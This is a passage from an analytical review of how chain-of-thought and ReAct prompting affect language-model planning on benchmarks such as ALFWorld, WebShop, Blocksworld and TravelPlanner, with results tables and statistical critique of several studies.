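Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on 500 WebShop shopping requests, giving it a single exemplar. It bought a product that met every requirement in 30.1% of cases with Act-only prompting and 40.0% with ReAct. This difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The average score, which gives credit for partial matches, rose only from 62.3 to 66.6. Yao and colleagues found from examples that the ReAct agent was better at connecting messy product descriptions with the request. In one example, it noted in a thought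 that an ottoman came in a suitable size and colour, which is a matter of careful reading more than planning. Human experts explored more products, rephrased more searches and succeeded 59.6% of the time.

| Method on WebShop | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 1,012 human records | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Act-only prompting | 62.3 | 30.1% |
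| ReAct prompting | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Adding thoughts helped much less on factual questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, Act-only prompting answered 25.7% correctly, ReAct 27.4% and chain-of-thought prompting, which had no access to Wikipedia, 29.4%. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, Act-only prompting scored 58.9%, ReAct 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong HotpotQA answers each from ReAct and chain-of-thought prompting. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. Reasoning errors, including loops in which the agent repeated itself, accounted for 47% of the ReAct failures and 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. Combining the two methods gave the best results, 35.1% on HotpotQA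 and 64.6% on FEVER.

Results also depended on the model. A version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, won 78.4% of the ALFWorld games with ReAct, against 70.9% for PaLM-540B. PaLM's score is the highest of several attempts, whereas GPT-3 was tested only with the prompts that had worked best for PaLM. Yao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's training to follow instructions may have helped. The result shows that ReAct prompts work with a second model, but not how much the thoughts contributed, because they report no Act-only score for GPT-3. Smaller models had trouble with the format. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods with the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, but it became the best after those models were trained further on 3,000 successful records.

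### Blocksworld with every state written out

None of these tests required a complete plan in which every action was possible. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* reports a stricter test, in which GPT-4 wrote plans for 600 Blocksworld problems and the plan validator VAL checked them.

The chain-of-thought prompt contained one example, which gave the state before each action, the reason the action was possible, and the state afterwards. An explanation of what makes a plan correct followed the example, and the prompt instructed GPT-4 to annotate its own plan in the same way. The one-shot prompt contained a solved problem without annotations.

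| Prompt for GPT-4 | Blocksworld, valid plans out of 600 | Mystery Blocksworld, valid plans out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 210 (35.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| One-shot | 206 (34.3%) | 26 (4.3%) |
| One-shot with chain of thought | 214 (35.7%) | 54 (9.0%) |

On ordinary Blocksworld, writing out the states and reasons produced eight more valid plans than the one-shot prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language of the problem mattered far more. GPT-4 solved only 75 problems when the one-shot prompt used PDDL instead of English. GPT-3, an older model, solved only 122 of the 600 problems even after additional training on 1,000 solved problems.

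Chain-of-thought prompting doubled the number of valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names. The increase is too large to attribute to chance. The annotations may have made GPT-4 consult the stated rules when the names gave no useful guidance. Still, 91% of its plans failed, and the paper reports no chain-of-thought result for the version that uses random strings as names.

GPT-4 failed on nearly two thirds of small Blocksworld problems written in plain English, even though the prompt asked it to keep track of the state. This suggests that models don't fail at Blocksworld merely because the prompt lacks that instruction. A separate study of how far such exemplars generalise explains the reasons in more detail.

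### Travel itineraries

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test closer to everyday planning, with 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The test set contains 1,000 of these. A plan has to name transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day. A program checks it against eight common-sense constraints, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, and up to five constraints set by the request, such as the budget or room type. The final pass rate counts only plans that satisfy all of them. Students wrote a valid plan for every request, and the researchers then set the budget based on that plan's cost, so a solution always exists but the budget may be tight.

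Xie and colleagues ran the test in two modes. In the two-stage mode, an agent must collect the information with search tools before planning. In the sole-planning mode, the prompt supplies the cities and all the necessary details. They compared prompting methods only in the sole-planning mode and only with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The prompts contained no examples, unlike those in the original ReAct experiments.

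| Prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo | Delivered a plan | Common-sense constraints met | Requested constraints met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 59.5% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 100% | 64.4% | 9.8% | 0.4% |
| ReAct | 81.6% | 45.9% | 10.7% | 0.7% |

Out of 1,000 requests, the three prompts produced six, four and seven acceptable plans. These scores are too close to zero to show which method is better, since a prompt could improve the reasoning considerably and still not produce a plan that meets every requirement. The partial scores are slightly more informative. Chain-of-thought prompting met about five percentage points more of the common-sense constraints. ReAct met fewer, and it produced no plan for nearly a fifth of the requests.

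*TravelPlanner* reports in its abstract that GPT-4 had a success rate of 0.6%. That figure comes from the two-stage mode, where GPT-4-Turbo collected information with ReAct. With direct prompting in the sole-planning mode, it passed 4.4% of the requests. This does not show that ReAct made GPT-4 worse, because in the two-stage mode the agent also had to find the information, and it often failed to. Invalid actions accounted for 37.3% of its tool errors, and it would repeat an action after learning that it had not worked.

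Even when it had all the information, GPT-4-Turbo stayed within budget in only 25% to 37% of cases, depending on the difficulty, and met its accommodation's minimum length of stay in only 29% to 37%. Both constraints apply to the whole trip, so a choice that looks sensible for one day can break them later. Agents also failed to act on their own reasoning. In one example, an agent using Reflexion, an extension of ReAct in which the agent reviews its failed attempts, wrote that it needed to keep costs down and then chose items without considering price.

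Scores on TravelPlanner have risen greatly since then, mainly because researchers combined the model with other software. *Formal-LLM* (2024), an early example, constrained GPT-4 with a formal description of permissible plans and raised the pass rate from 0.6% to 9.2%. *TriFlow* (2025), which divides the work between several agents and revises the itinerary up to eight times, reports 91.1% on the 180 validation requests with GPT-4o. GPT-4-Turbo with direct prompting had scored 4.4% on the same requests. The change of model is unlikely to account for most of this 87-point rise.

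Simpler systems remain well below that level. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) reports 20% to 25% for a single-agent baseline and 35% to 45% when a refining step is added. All of these rates are multiples of five, which suggests a small sample. Language models can now score well on TravelPlanner, but the recent high scores come from systems that revise their plans, so they are not evidence for chain-of-thought or ReAct prompting alone.

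### How planning compares with other tasks

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked where chain-of-thought prompting helps. They searched the papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct prompting, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. They found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's answer contained an equals sign.

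To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated problem solving into two stages. In planning, the model turns the question into a formal description, such as a short Python program. In execution, the model or a computer works out the result. When the model wrote the program and then answered immediately, it got little of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting. It got most of the benefit when it also worked through the program step by step, and running the program on a computer usually did better still. They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting mainly helps a model carry out steps and keep track of the results.

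"Planning" in this sense means setting up a problem, not finding a series of actions. Planning in the usual sense counts as symbolic under their definition, because languages such as PDDL give it an agreed formal system. But GPT-4 gained only about one point in Blocksworld, compared with the roughly 14 points one might expect for a symbolic task, possibly because many symbolic tasks supply the steps. To say which side of a coin is up after four people have had a turn, a model only has to follow what happened, while in Blocksworld it also has to decide what should happen. This explanation is incomplete, since the symbolic category also includes finding the shortest path through a network, where the model has to choose as well.

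Sprague and colleagues provide little evidence on planning. They left long-horizon planning out of their own experiments, apart from some questions in BiGGen Bench, a collection of open-ended tasks that another language model grades. Asking models to plan their response before writing it improved results only mildly there. Their survey of papers also excluded systems with external tools, so it provides no evidence about agents that use ReAct to act in an environment.

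### Large, modest and absent gains

| Test | Model | Tasks | Comparison | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, best of six | PaLM-540B | 134 | Act-only 45%, ReAct 71% | 26 |
| SayCan instructions | PaLM-540B | 120 | Direct 80.8%, chain of thought 91.7% | 10.9 |
| WebShop | PaLM-540B | 500 | Act-only 30.1%, ReAct 40.0% | 9.9 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 600 | One-shot 4.3%, chain of thought 9.0% | 4.7 |
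| Blocksworld | GPT-4 | 600 | One-shot 34.3%, chain of thought 35.7% | 1.3 |
| TravelPlanner | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,000 | Direct 0.6%, ReAct 0.7% | 0.1 |
| TravelPlanner | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1,000 | Direct 0.6%, chain of thought 0.4% | −0.2 |

Only the ALFWorld gain was large, and it stays large when average trials are compared instead of the best ones. The gains on robot instructions, shopping and Mystery Blocksworld were modest. On ordinary Blocksworld and complete travel plans, any gain could have been due to chance. The techniques did best on tasks where common knowledge or careful reading helped a lot, and worst where one bad step or broken constraint ruined the whole plan. But the studies also used different models, and the ALFWorld prompts included examples that matched the tasks, while the TravelPlanner prompts had none. The early results don't show which of these differences explains the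 uneven gains.

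## Does chain-of-thought teach a model a planning procedure?

A chain-of-thought exemplar can demonstrate a complete procedure, such as dismantling every tower of blocks and then building the required ones. A model that learned this procedure could apply it to larger problems, while one that only imitated the exemplar would do worse as the problems looked less like it. Stechly and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024, revised March 2025) tested for this difference in Blocksworld with GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They used problems with 3 to 20 blocks, compared with 3 to 5 in PlanBench, and varied how closely the prompt fitted the problem.

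### Five prompts, from general to specific

The five prompts differ in what they demonstrate and in how many problems the demonstration applies to:

- Zero-shot chain of thought adds "Let's think step by step" and demonstrates nothing. It applies to any task.
- The state-tracking prompt has exemplars that annotate every action with the states around it, like the prompt that barely helped GPT-4 on PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems. This format suits any problem that PDDL can express.
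- The universal prompt demonstrates the recipe that solves every Blocksworld problem: put all the blocks on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up.
- The stacking prompt covers only "table-to-stack" problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The model has to find the bottom block in the goal and add the others in order.
- The lexicographic prompt covers table-to-stack problems in which the block names always follow the same order. The model doesn't even have to work out the order from the goal.

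Table-to-stack problems are among the easiest planning problems. The model doesn't have to dismantle anything, and the subgoals don't interfere with each other if it builds upwards. A tower of *n* blocks takes exactly 2(*n* − 1) actions, so 20 blocks take 38. A mixed problem of the same size can take nearly twice as many with the universal recipe.

For each prompt with exemplars, the comparison condition used exemplars that gave only the plans. The original version of the paper reports these results for GPT-4, with each prompt tested on the kind of problem it was meant for:

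| Prompt | Test problems | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Mixed Blocksworld | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| State-tracking | Mixed Blocksworld | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Universal | Mixed Blocksworld | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| Stacking | Table-to-stack | 8.8% | 59.3% |

There were 270 mixed problems and 261 table-to-stack problems. The instruction to think step by step therefore produced three more valid plans, and the state-tracking prompt produced eight fewer. Both changes are small enough to be chance, and the paper gives no error bars. The universal prompt produced 58 more valid plans and the stacking prompt 132 more, increases too large to be chance.

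The state-tracking prompt probably failed because a record of the current state shows which actions are possible but not which one to choose. With 20 blocks, the model must also write a long description of the state before and after every action, and each description is another chance to make a mistake. Only the universal and stacking prompts produced large gains, and both demonstrate how to choose the next action.

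The lexicographic test adds little evidence. Fixing the order of the names leaves essentially one problem for each tower height, and the test had only 17 problems, so a single plan changes the score by about 6 percentage points. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because a model could reach it by continuing a familiar sequence of names without reading the goal.

### Taller towers

The percentages above are averages over all sizes. When Stechly and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of blocks, the gains shrink quickly once the towers are taller than those in the exemplars. This happens even with the stacking prompt, although stacking 20 blocks takes the same procedure as stacking a few, repeated more times. A person who understood the exemplars would find the tall tower tedious but no harder to plan.

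"Chain of Thoughtlessness?" concludes that the models did not learn a general procedure from the demonstrations. It attributes the improvement to prompts engineered for a narrow class of problems. It also points out that someone has to write correct reasoning for each class, and anyone who can do that already knows how to solve those problems. For table-to-stack problems, a few lines of ordinary code would give a valid plan every time.

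The decline is strong evidence that the models could not reliably carry out the procedure at greater lengths, but weaker evidence that they had not learned it. A model that had learned the stacking procedure but slipped at random in 2.6% of its actions would solve about 90% of the three-block problems and 37% of the twenty-block problems. If the test problems were spread evenly from 3 to 20 blocks, it would solve about 60% overall, close to GPT-4's actual average.

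If a model makes random slips, its accuracy should fall gradually as problems grow, starting with the smallest. If it imitates the exemplars, its accuracy should fall mainly on problems larger than those exemplars. The mistakes should also differ. One misplaced block in an otherwise correct tower suggests a slip, while a plan that builds from the top down, or stops at the height of the exemplars' towers, suggests that the model never had the procedure. The percentage of valid plans can't distinguish these cases because it counts all failed plans the same way.

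### The universal recipe on the same problems

The scores of 28.8% with the universal prompt and 59.3% with the stacking prompt come from different problems, and table-to-stack problems are easier. The gap is therefore not good evidence that a narrower prompt teaches better.

Stechly and colleagues also tested the more general prompts on the table-to-stack problems, where the universal prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy from 6.1% to 51.3%. With the same universal prompt, moving to these easier problems raises accuracy by 22.5 points, from 28.8% to 51.3%. Replacing the universal prompt with the stacking prompt adds only 8 more points, so most of the narrow prompt's apparent benefit comes from the easier problems. Those 8 points amount to 21 plans out of 261, slightly less than two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent. With Claude 3 Opus, the universal prompt did better than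 the stacking prompt.

These table-to-stack results contradict the paper's statement that only the narrowest prompt keeps the gain. A prompt that applies to every Blocksworld problem raised GPT-4's score on this subset by 45 points, compared with about 50 for a prompt written specifically for the subset. The March 2025 revision still contains the statement. It removes the table of results on each prompt's intended problems and shows those results only in a chart, so the table-to-stack results are now the first table in the paper.

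The results support a narrower claim, that exemplars need to contain a method for the domain at hand. They don't show that the method must be specific to one type of problem within the domain. The universal and stacking prompts both demonstrate how to build a tower, and the two general prompts do not. On a table-to-stack problem, the first half of the universal prompt's method is unnecessary because all the blocks are already on the table. GPT-4 had to skip that half and apply the other, which is a modest generalisation but more than copying.

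Mixed problems are a harder test of the universal prompt because they require both halves of the recipe. GPT-4 failed on 71% of them. That is a poor result, since the prompt included a complete demonstration and the recipe never requires a difficult choice.

### Coins, letters and sums

Blocksworld might be unusually hard for language models. To check, Stechly and colleagues made longer versions of three tasks from earlier research on chain-of-thought prompting.

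In the coin task, the model works out which side of a coin is up after people either flip it or leave it alone. Wei and colleagues had used only a few people. Here the improvement carried over to much longer problems, making the coin task the one clear success among the three. However, the task is very easy to do well on, because the model only needs to remember one of two states and change it when somebody flips the coin, and guessing is right half the time.

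On Zhou and colleagues' last-letter task, accuracy again fell as the lists grew. Stechly and colleagues also tested two variants of the task. In one, the model had to join the last vowel of each word, and in the other, the first letter of the first word, the second letter of the second word and so on. Accuracy was lower on both, even with exemplars that demonstrated the new rule. Length cannot explain the difference, because the number of steps was the same. The new steps may be harder, or the models may have been relying on familiarity with the original task.

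The results also include a condition called "Incorrect CoT", but the paper does not describe how its exemplars were incorrect, so the condition can't show whether the content of the reasoning matters. If the exemplars followed the right method but contained false intermediate results, a model could do well by learning the method and ignoring the mistakes. If they demonstrated the wrong method, good results would mean that the model was hardly using the demonstration.

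The arithmetic task is the most informative. The model has to simplify nested expressions that combine single-digit numbers using the four basic operations, such as 3 × (9 − (2 + 4)). Every intermediate result stays between 1 and 9, so only 118 different one-step calculations are possible: 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions. The models answered all 118 correctly when given them one at a time, but failed on long expressions made from the same calculations.

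Small, independent errors that compound over the steps could explain such failures, but gaps in basic arithmetic are unlikely to explain widespread failure on long expressions. Such gaps should have shown up in the 118 tests. A model that got one operation in 40 wrong would pass all of them only about 5% of the time, and even that model would get nearly half of all 30-operation expressions right.

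The result is still consistent with compounding errors of another kind. In a long expression, the model must also find the innermost brackets, copy the rest of the expression correctly and put each result in the right place. A problem with one operation requires almost none of this. If these tasks carried a constant risk of error, accuracy would still fall exponentially with length. The risk could also grow with length, since there is more text to track. Testing the operations separately shows that knowing every step is not enough to carry out the procedure, but it cannot show which of these tasks fails or whether they become harder as the expression gets longer.

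The same distinction applies to Blocksworld, where a model may correctly identify when it can stack one block on another and still pick the wrong next block in a tower of 20.

### Plans that are possible but miss the goal

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, object to judging chain of thought only by the number of valid plans. A single wrong action makes a 30-action plan invalid, so a method could prevent many mistakes without producing more valid plans. They therefore also measure how many plans are executable, whether or not they reach the goal. They cite Stechly and colleagues as finding that chain-of-thought prompting did not improve validity, which is true of the two general prompts but not of the universal and stacking prompts.

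One study used training instead of prompting. It trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 4,000 problems from each of eight planning domains, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. On new problems of the same lengths, 99.3% of the model's plans were valid. On problems that needed 17 to 32 actions, only 34.8% were valid, and in Blocksworld the figure fell from 98.5% to 13.5%. In two domains absent from the training data, the model produced no valid plans.

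They then trained versions of the model to write intermediate steps between the actions. In "State CoT", the model writes the preconditions and effects of each action. In "Goal CoT", it repeats the goal and estimates how many actions remain. All the versions in this table also learned from problems with their sentences in shuffled order:

| What the model writes | Longer plans: valid | Longer plans: executable | New domains: valid | New domains: executable |
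|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 35.0% | 48.3% | 0% | 75.5% |
| Actions with State CoT | 29.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Actions with Goal CoT | 12.1% | 18.7% | 5.5% | 53.4% |
| Actions with both | 23.8% | 39.3% | 0% | 90.8% |

In the new domains, State CoT made every plan executable, but none reached its goal. The model had become better at recognising which actions were allowed without becoming better at choosing useful ones. A count of valid plans would have missed this improvement. However, an executable plan may make no progress towards its goal. In Blocksworld, for example, a plan can repeatedly pick up the same block and put it down. Huang and colleagues exclude plans of three actions or fewer, but this does not exclude longer plans of this kind.

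Much of the gain also came from shuffling the sentences in the training problems rather than from chain of thought. Shuffling raised executability in the new domains from 20.1% to 75.5%, and State CoT then added less than half as many percentage points.

Chain of thought did not help by either measure on longer plans in familiar domains. Goal CoT was especially harmful, perhaps because the model had to predict how many actions remained and tended to predict numbers it had seen in training. Huang and colleagues write that goal CoT brought no improvement outside the training distribution, but it was the only one of these versions to produce any valid plans in the new domains.

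In another experiment, they gave the model the first 15 correct actions of a long plan and asked it to finish, so that the rest was no longer than the plans in its training data. The version with both kinds of written step had scored lowest on the complete problem, with 23.8% valid plans, but now scored highest, with 54.2%. Chain of thought evidently helped the model when the part left to plan was of familiar length, even though it had hurt when the model had to produce the whole plan.

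This partly supports the objection, since the written steps contain useful information that a failed plan can hide. But it also agrees with Stechly and colleagues' main finding. In both studies, the benefit depends on the new problem being about as long as the examples, whether those are in the prompt or the training data.

### Later models and procedures in words

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, so a newer model might learn more from the same exemplars. The closest later test, *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025), gives the model a procedure in words instead of a worked demonstration. It used o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. The prompt contained the rules of Blocksworld and one example plan, without the problem that plan solved or any reasoning. One condition added a handwritten strategy, which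 was essentially the recipe from Stechly and colleagues' universal prompt, along with the main constraints and some common mistakes. In another condition, the larger model o1 wrote the strategy.

| Blocks | Problems | No strategy | Strategy by o1 | Handwritten strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | 50 | 30% | 32–56% | 98% |
| 10–12 | 20 | 0% | 5% | 85% |
| 18–19 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The range in the first row covers three strategies that o1 wrote. Only the best of them went on to the larger problems.

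The model o1-mini solved 14 of the 20 largest problems with the handwritten strategy and none without it. The strategy also reduced average reasoning on the smallest problems from 6,754 tokens to 2,435, which suggests that the model followed it instead of searching for a plan.

The remaining failures look like occasional slips. When Borro and colleagues let the model retry its failed problems up to four times, it solved every problem of every size with the handwritten strategy. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would be expected to do this, but one that had misunderstood the procedure would keep failing. In a separate test on the smallest problems, using either o1's strategies or none, telling the model what had gone wrong worked about as well as repeating the original prompt.

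A general procedure in a prompt can therefore help a model solve problems much larger than any example, at least when its training has prepared it to work through long procedures. This weakens any broad reading of Stechly and colleagues' conclusion, but it does not test their specific claim about demonstrations, because the model and the form of the prompt were both different. In the Blocksworld tests, Borro and colleagues did not give the same strategy to an ordinary model or compare it with a worked exemplar. The model may also have already learned the strategy and only needed an instruction to use it. Borro and colleagues add that many domains have no procedure that breaks down into such simple steps.

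*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reached a different result with two other puzzles. It gave reasoning models complete algorithms for Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, and Checker Jumping, in which two sets of pieces swap places along a line. A simulator checked every move. The algorithms did not improve performance, and the models still began to fail at about the same puzzle size.

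Two differences may explain why the recipe helped in one study but not the other. The solution to Tower of Hanoi is a standard example in programming textbooks, so the prompt may have added no new information. The puzzle also requires at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, or 1,023 for ten, while the Blocksworld recipe never takes more than 72 actions for 19 blocks. A model that can follow a procedure for dozens of steps may still fail when the procedure takes a thousand.

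Research on exemplars has produced mixed results. In mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that worked exemplars no longer make recent strong models more accurate than the zero-shot instruction does. The exemplars mainly set the format of the answer, and the models tend to ignore the reasoning in them, though weaker models may still benefit. A model that already knows how to do the mathematics has little to learn from a demonstration. o1-mini's failures on large Blocksworld problems suggest that planning can be different, since the right strategy helped so much there.

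The choice of exemplars still matters in planning. *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity* (2025) selects exemplars whose plans have action sequences similar to those the new problem needs. In Blocksworld, these exemplars worked better than randomly chosen ones, even when the new problems had a different number of blocks. However, such exemplars are hard to choose before the solution is known. The exemplars also contained plans without chains of thought, so this result does not test written reasoning.

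Many planning problems have no fixed procedure to demonstrate, and the planner has to search. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) uses the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. A solution has only three steps, with up to 48 options at a step. Major language models given chain-of-thought exemplars imitated the exemplars' style but often reached wrong solutions. An exemplar usually shows only the three steps that worked, without the failed attempts or the reason for choosing one pair of numbers over another, so it doesn't teach the model how to find the answer.

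The 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid, also requires search. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four newer models on it with zero-shot, chain-of-thought and "algorithm-of-thoughts" prompts, the last of which demonstrate a search. Apart from GPT-5-Thinking, the models rarely solved a puzzle with any of these prompts. Success also did not fall steadily as the shortest solution got longer. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-5-mini solved none of the puzzles in the two groups with the shortest solutions, but 10% of those in the middle group. If errors at a constant rate were the only problem, the puzzles with the shortest solutions should have been the easiest.

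## Which part of a ReAct prompt produces its gains?

In a ReAct prompt, the exemplars solve the same type of task the agent faces, and they include thoughts that come between the actions and give useful advice. Yao and colleagues mainly compared ReAct with Act-only prompting, which removes the thoughts and keeps the rest. Their average gain of about 22 points in ALFWorld therefore comes from the thoughts as a whole, but the comparison doesn't show whether the thoughts' position or content mattered.

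Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, varied the components of the ReAct prompt one at a time. They reported an earlier version of the same study in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024), so the two papers are not independent evidence. The earlier version covers only ALFWorld and has no Act-only condition. In both papers, the researchers conclude that ReAct's performance comes from the similarity between the exemplars and the task, not from the position or content of the thoughts. Their results support some parts of this conclusion much better than others.

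### Three questions and three altered prompts

They kept ReAct's code and changed only the exemplars. In one exemplar, the agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. The table shows one change for each of their three questions.

| Question | Original exemplars | Altered exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the thoughts go? | One thought before the search lists likely places; another, after the agent finds the apple, names the next step | A single opening thought covers everything, including "Once I find an apple, next I need to take it" |
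| What do the thoughts say? | They name subgoals and likely places | Every thought reads "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" |
| How closely do the exemplars match the task? | For a heating task, both exemplars show a person heating something | For a heating task, both exemplars show a person putting an object somewhere, with no heating |

The first two questions had four further variants. One replaced the names in the opening thought with phrases like "the object" and "the desired location". Another reversed the order of the sentences within the thoughts. A third added failed actions to the exemplars, and the fourth added both failed actions and thoughts explaining the failures.

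These are the percentages of ALFWorld games won:

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 34.3 | 44.0 | not reported | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| All thoughts first, names removed | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
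| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30.0 |

The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, but GPT-4 and Claude played only 60, ten of each type, to save money. If we treat the runs as independent, two scores near 50% must differ by about 18 points on 60 games, or 12 points on 134, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The 95% intervals in the journal version are the right width for 100 games, so they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude. Some of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, such as 46.6%, don't correspond to a whole number of games out of 134. They may be averages over the task types or come from a smaller sample.

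The two GPT-4 columns should not count as separate confirmations. The 2024 version attributes the first column's results to GPT-4-0613, but the journal version attributes the same results to GPT-4-0314. The two columns also match exactly in three of their seven shared rows.

### Does ReAct still beat Act-only prompting?

GPT-4-0613 won 42 of 60 games with Act-only prompting and 16 with ReAct, a difference far too large to be chance. The other three comparisons are inconclusive. Claude won eight more games with ReAct, GPT-3.5-Instruct won nine more, and GPT-3.5-Turbo won nine fewer. Bhambri and colleagues therefore failed to reproduce ReAct's advantage, but they found a clear disadvantage with only one model.

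GPT-4-0613 seems to have done badly whenever it had to write thoughts, regardless of their content, so bad advice in them is unlikely to be the cause. In the table above, it scored between 26.6% and 40% with every prompt that contained thoughts, including the empty placebo thoughts. It did much better with Act-only prompting and with the failed actions alone. The printed exemplar for the failed-actions condition contains no thoughts, although a diagram elsewhere in the paper shows some.

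One possible cause is the limit on turns. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that for two other ALFWorld agents, reasoning counts as one of the 50 permitted actions. If thoughts also counted as actions here, an agent that wrote many of them would have had fewer turns for the task. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-0613 also scored only 40% when its exemplars contained a single opening thought.

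Another possible cause is the wording of commands. Rozanov and Rei (2024), in *StateAct*, point out that older versions of ALFWorld accept "put apple 1 in/on table 1" but reject the same command with only "in" or only "on". Bhambri and colleagues describe a failed ReAct game in which the agent has a pencil and writes that it needs to put the pencil "in a shelf". It tries shelf after shelf and decides that none will accept the pencil. A badly worded command would produce this behaviour. When the agent wrote all its thoughts first, its opening thought used the game's own phrase, "in/on shelf", and it succeeded. The printed records leave out the commands, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

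Rozanov and Rei removed the "in/on" problem and corrected minor errors in ReAct's original exemplars. With a slightly older version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, they report 41% for Act-only prompting and 64% for ReAct. That 23-point gap is almost the same as the average gap in the original experiments. The gap was smaller across five open models, which averaged 51% with Act-only prompting and 58% with ReAct.

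Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, also found an advantage for ReAct. They tested four models on 134 ALFWorld games, with one example in the prompt and an explicit instruction about what to write before each action. They also tested a version in which the agent writes a single plan at the start, and their own method, in which the agent reflects on its situation relative to the goal.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Plan at the start only | Reflection at every step |
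|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 30.6% | 60.5% |

ReAct scored higher than prompting without thoughts with all four models, by 13 points on average. Three of the four gains are small enough that each could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain gains with all four.

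In Bhambri and colleagues' study, by contrast, GPT-4o won no ALFWorld games in any condition, including Act-only. It kept adding justifications to its commands, so the game could not interpret them. Llama 3.1 8B also won none, because it repeated incorrect actions until it ran out of turns. Kim and colleagues' results show that both models can play the game under a different set-up, so the zeros are not evidence of whether thoughts help.

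Claude had the same problem at first and scored zero with the original prompt. Bhambri and colleagues then told it to give one action at a time and always start with the action, and they used this instruction for all of Claude's reported results. The same instruction reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. Their prompts for GPT-4o did not include it. They also chose not to write a program to separate GPT-4o's commands from the justifications, because they had used no such program for the other models.

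These results make the low ReAct scores hard to interpret. PaLM-540B averaged 57% in the original experiments, while the newer models here scored between 23% and 57%. Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that ReAct does not carry over to newer models, but the later results suggest that the format of the prompt and the commands accounts for much of the drop. Still, a method that can lose most of its value over a small format mismatch is fragile, so users should compare ReAct with Act-only prompting on their own task.

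### Very low scores in WebShop

The WebShop results are even further from the original success rates of 30.1% for Act-only prompting and 40.0% for ReAct. Bhambri and colleagues tested six models and found these rates:

| Model | Requests | Act-only | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 500 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 500 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.5% | 7.4% |
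| GPT-4-0613 | 50 | 8% | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 4.6% | 2.2% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 1.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

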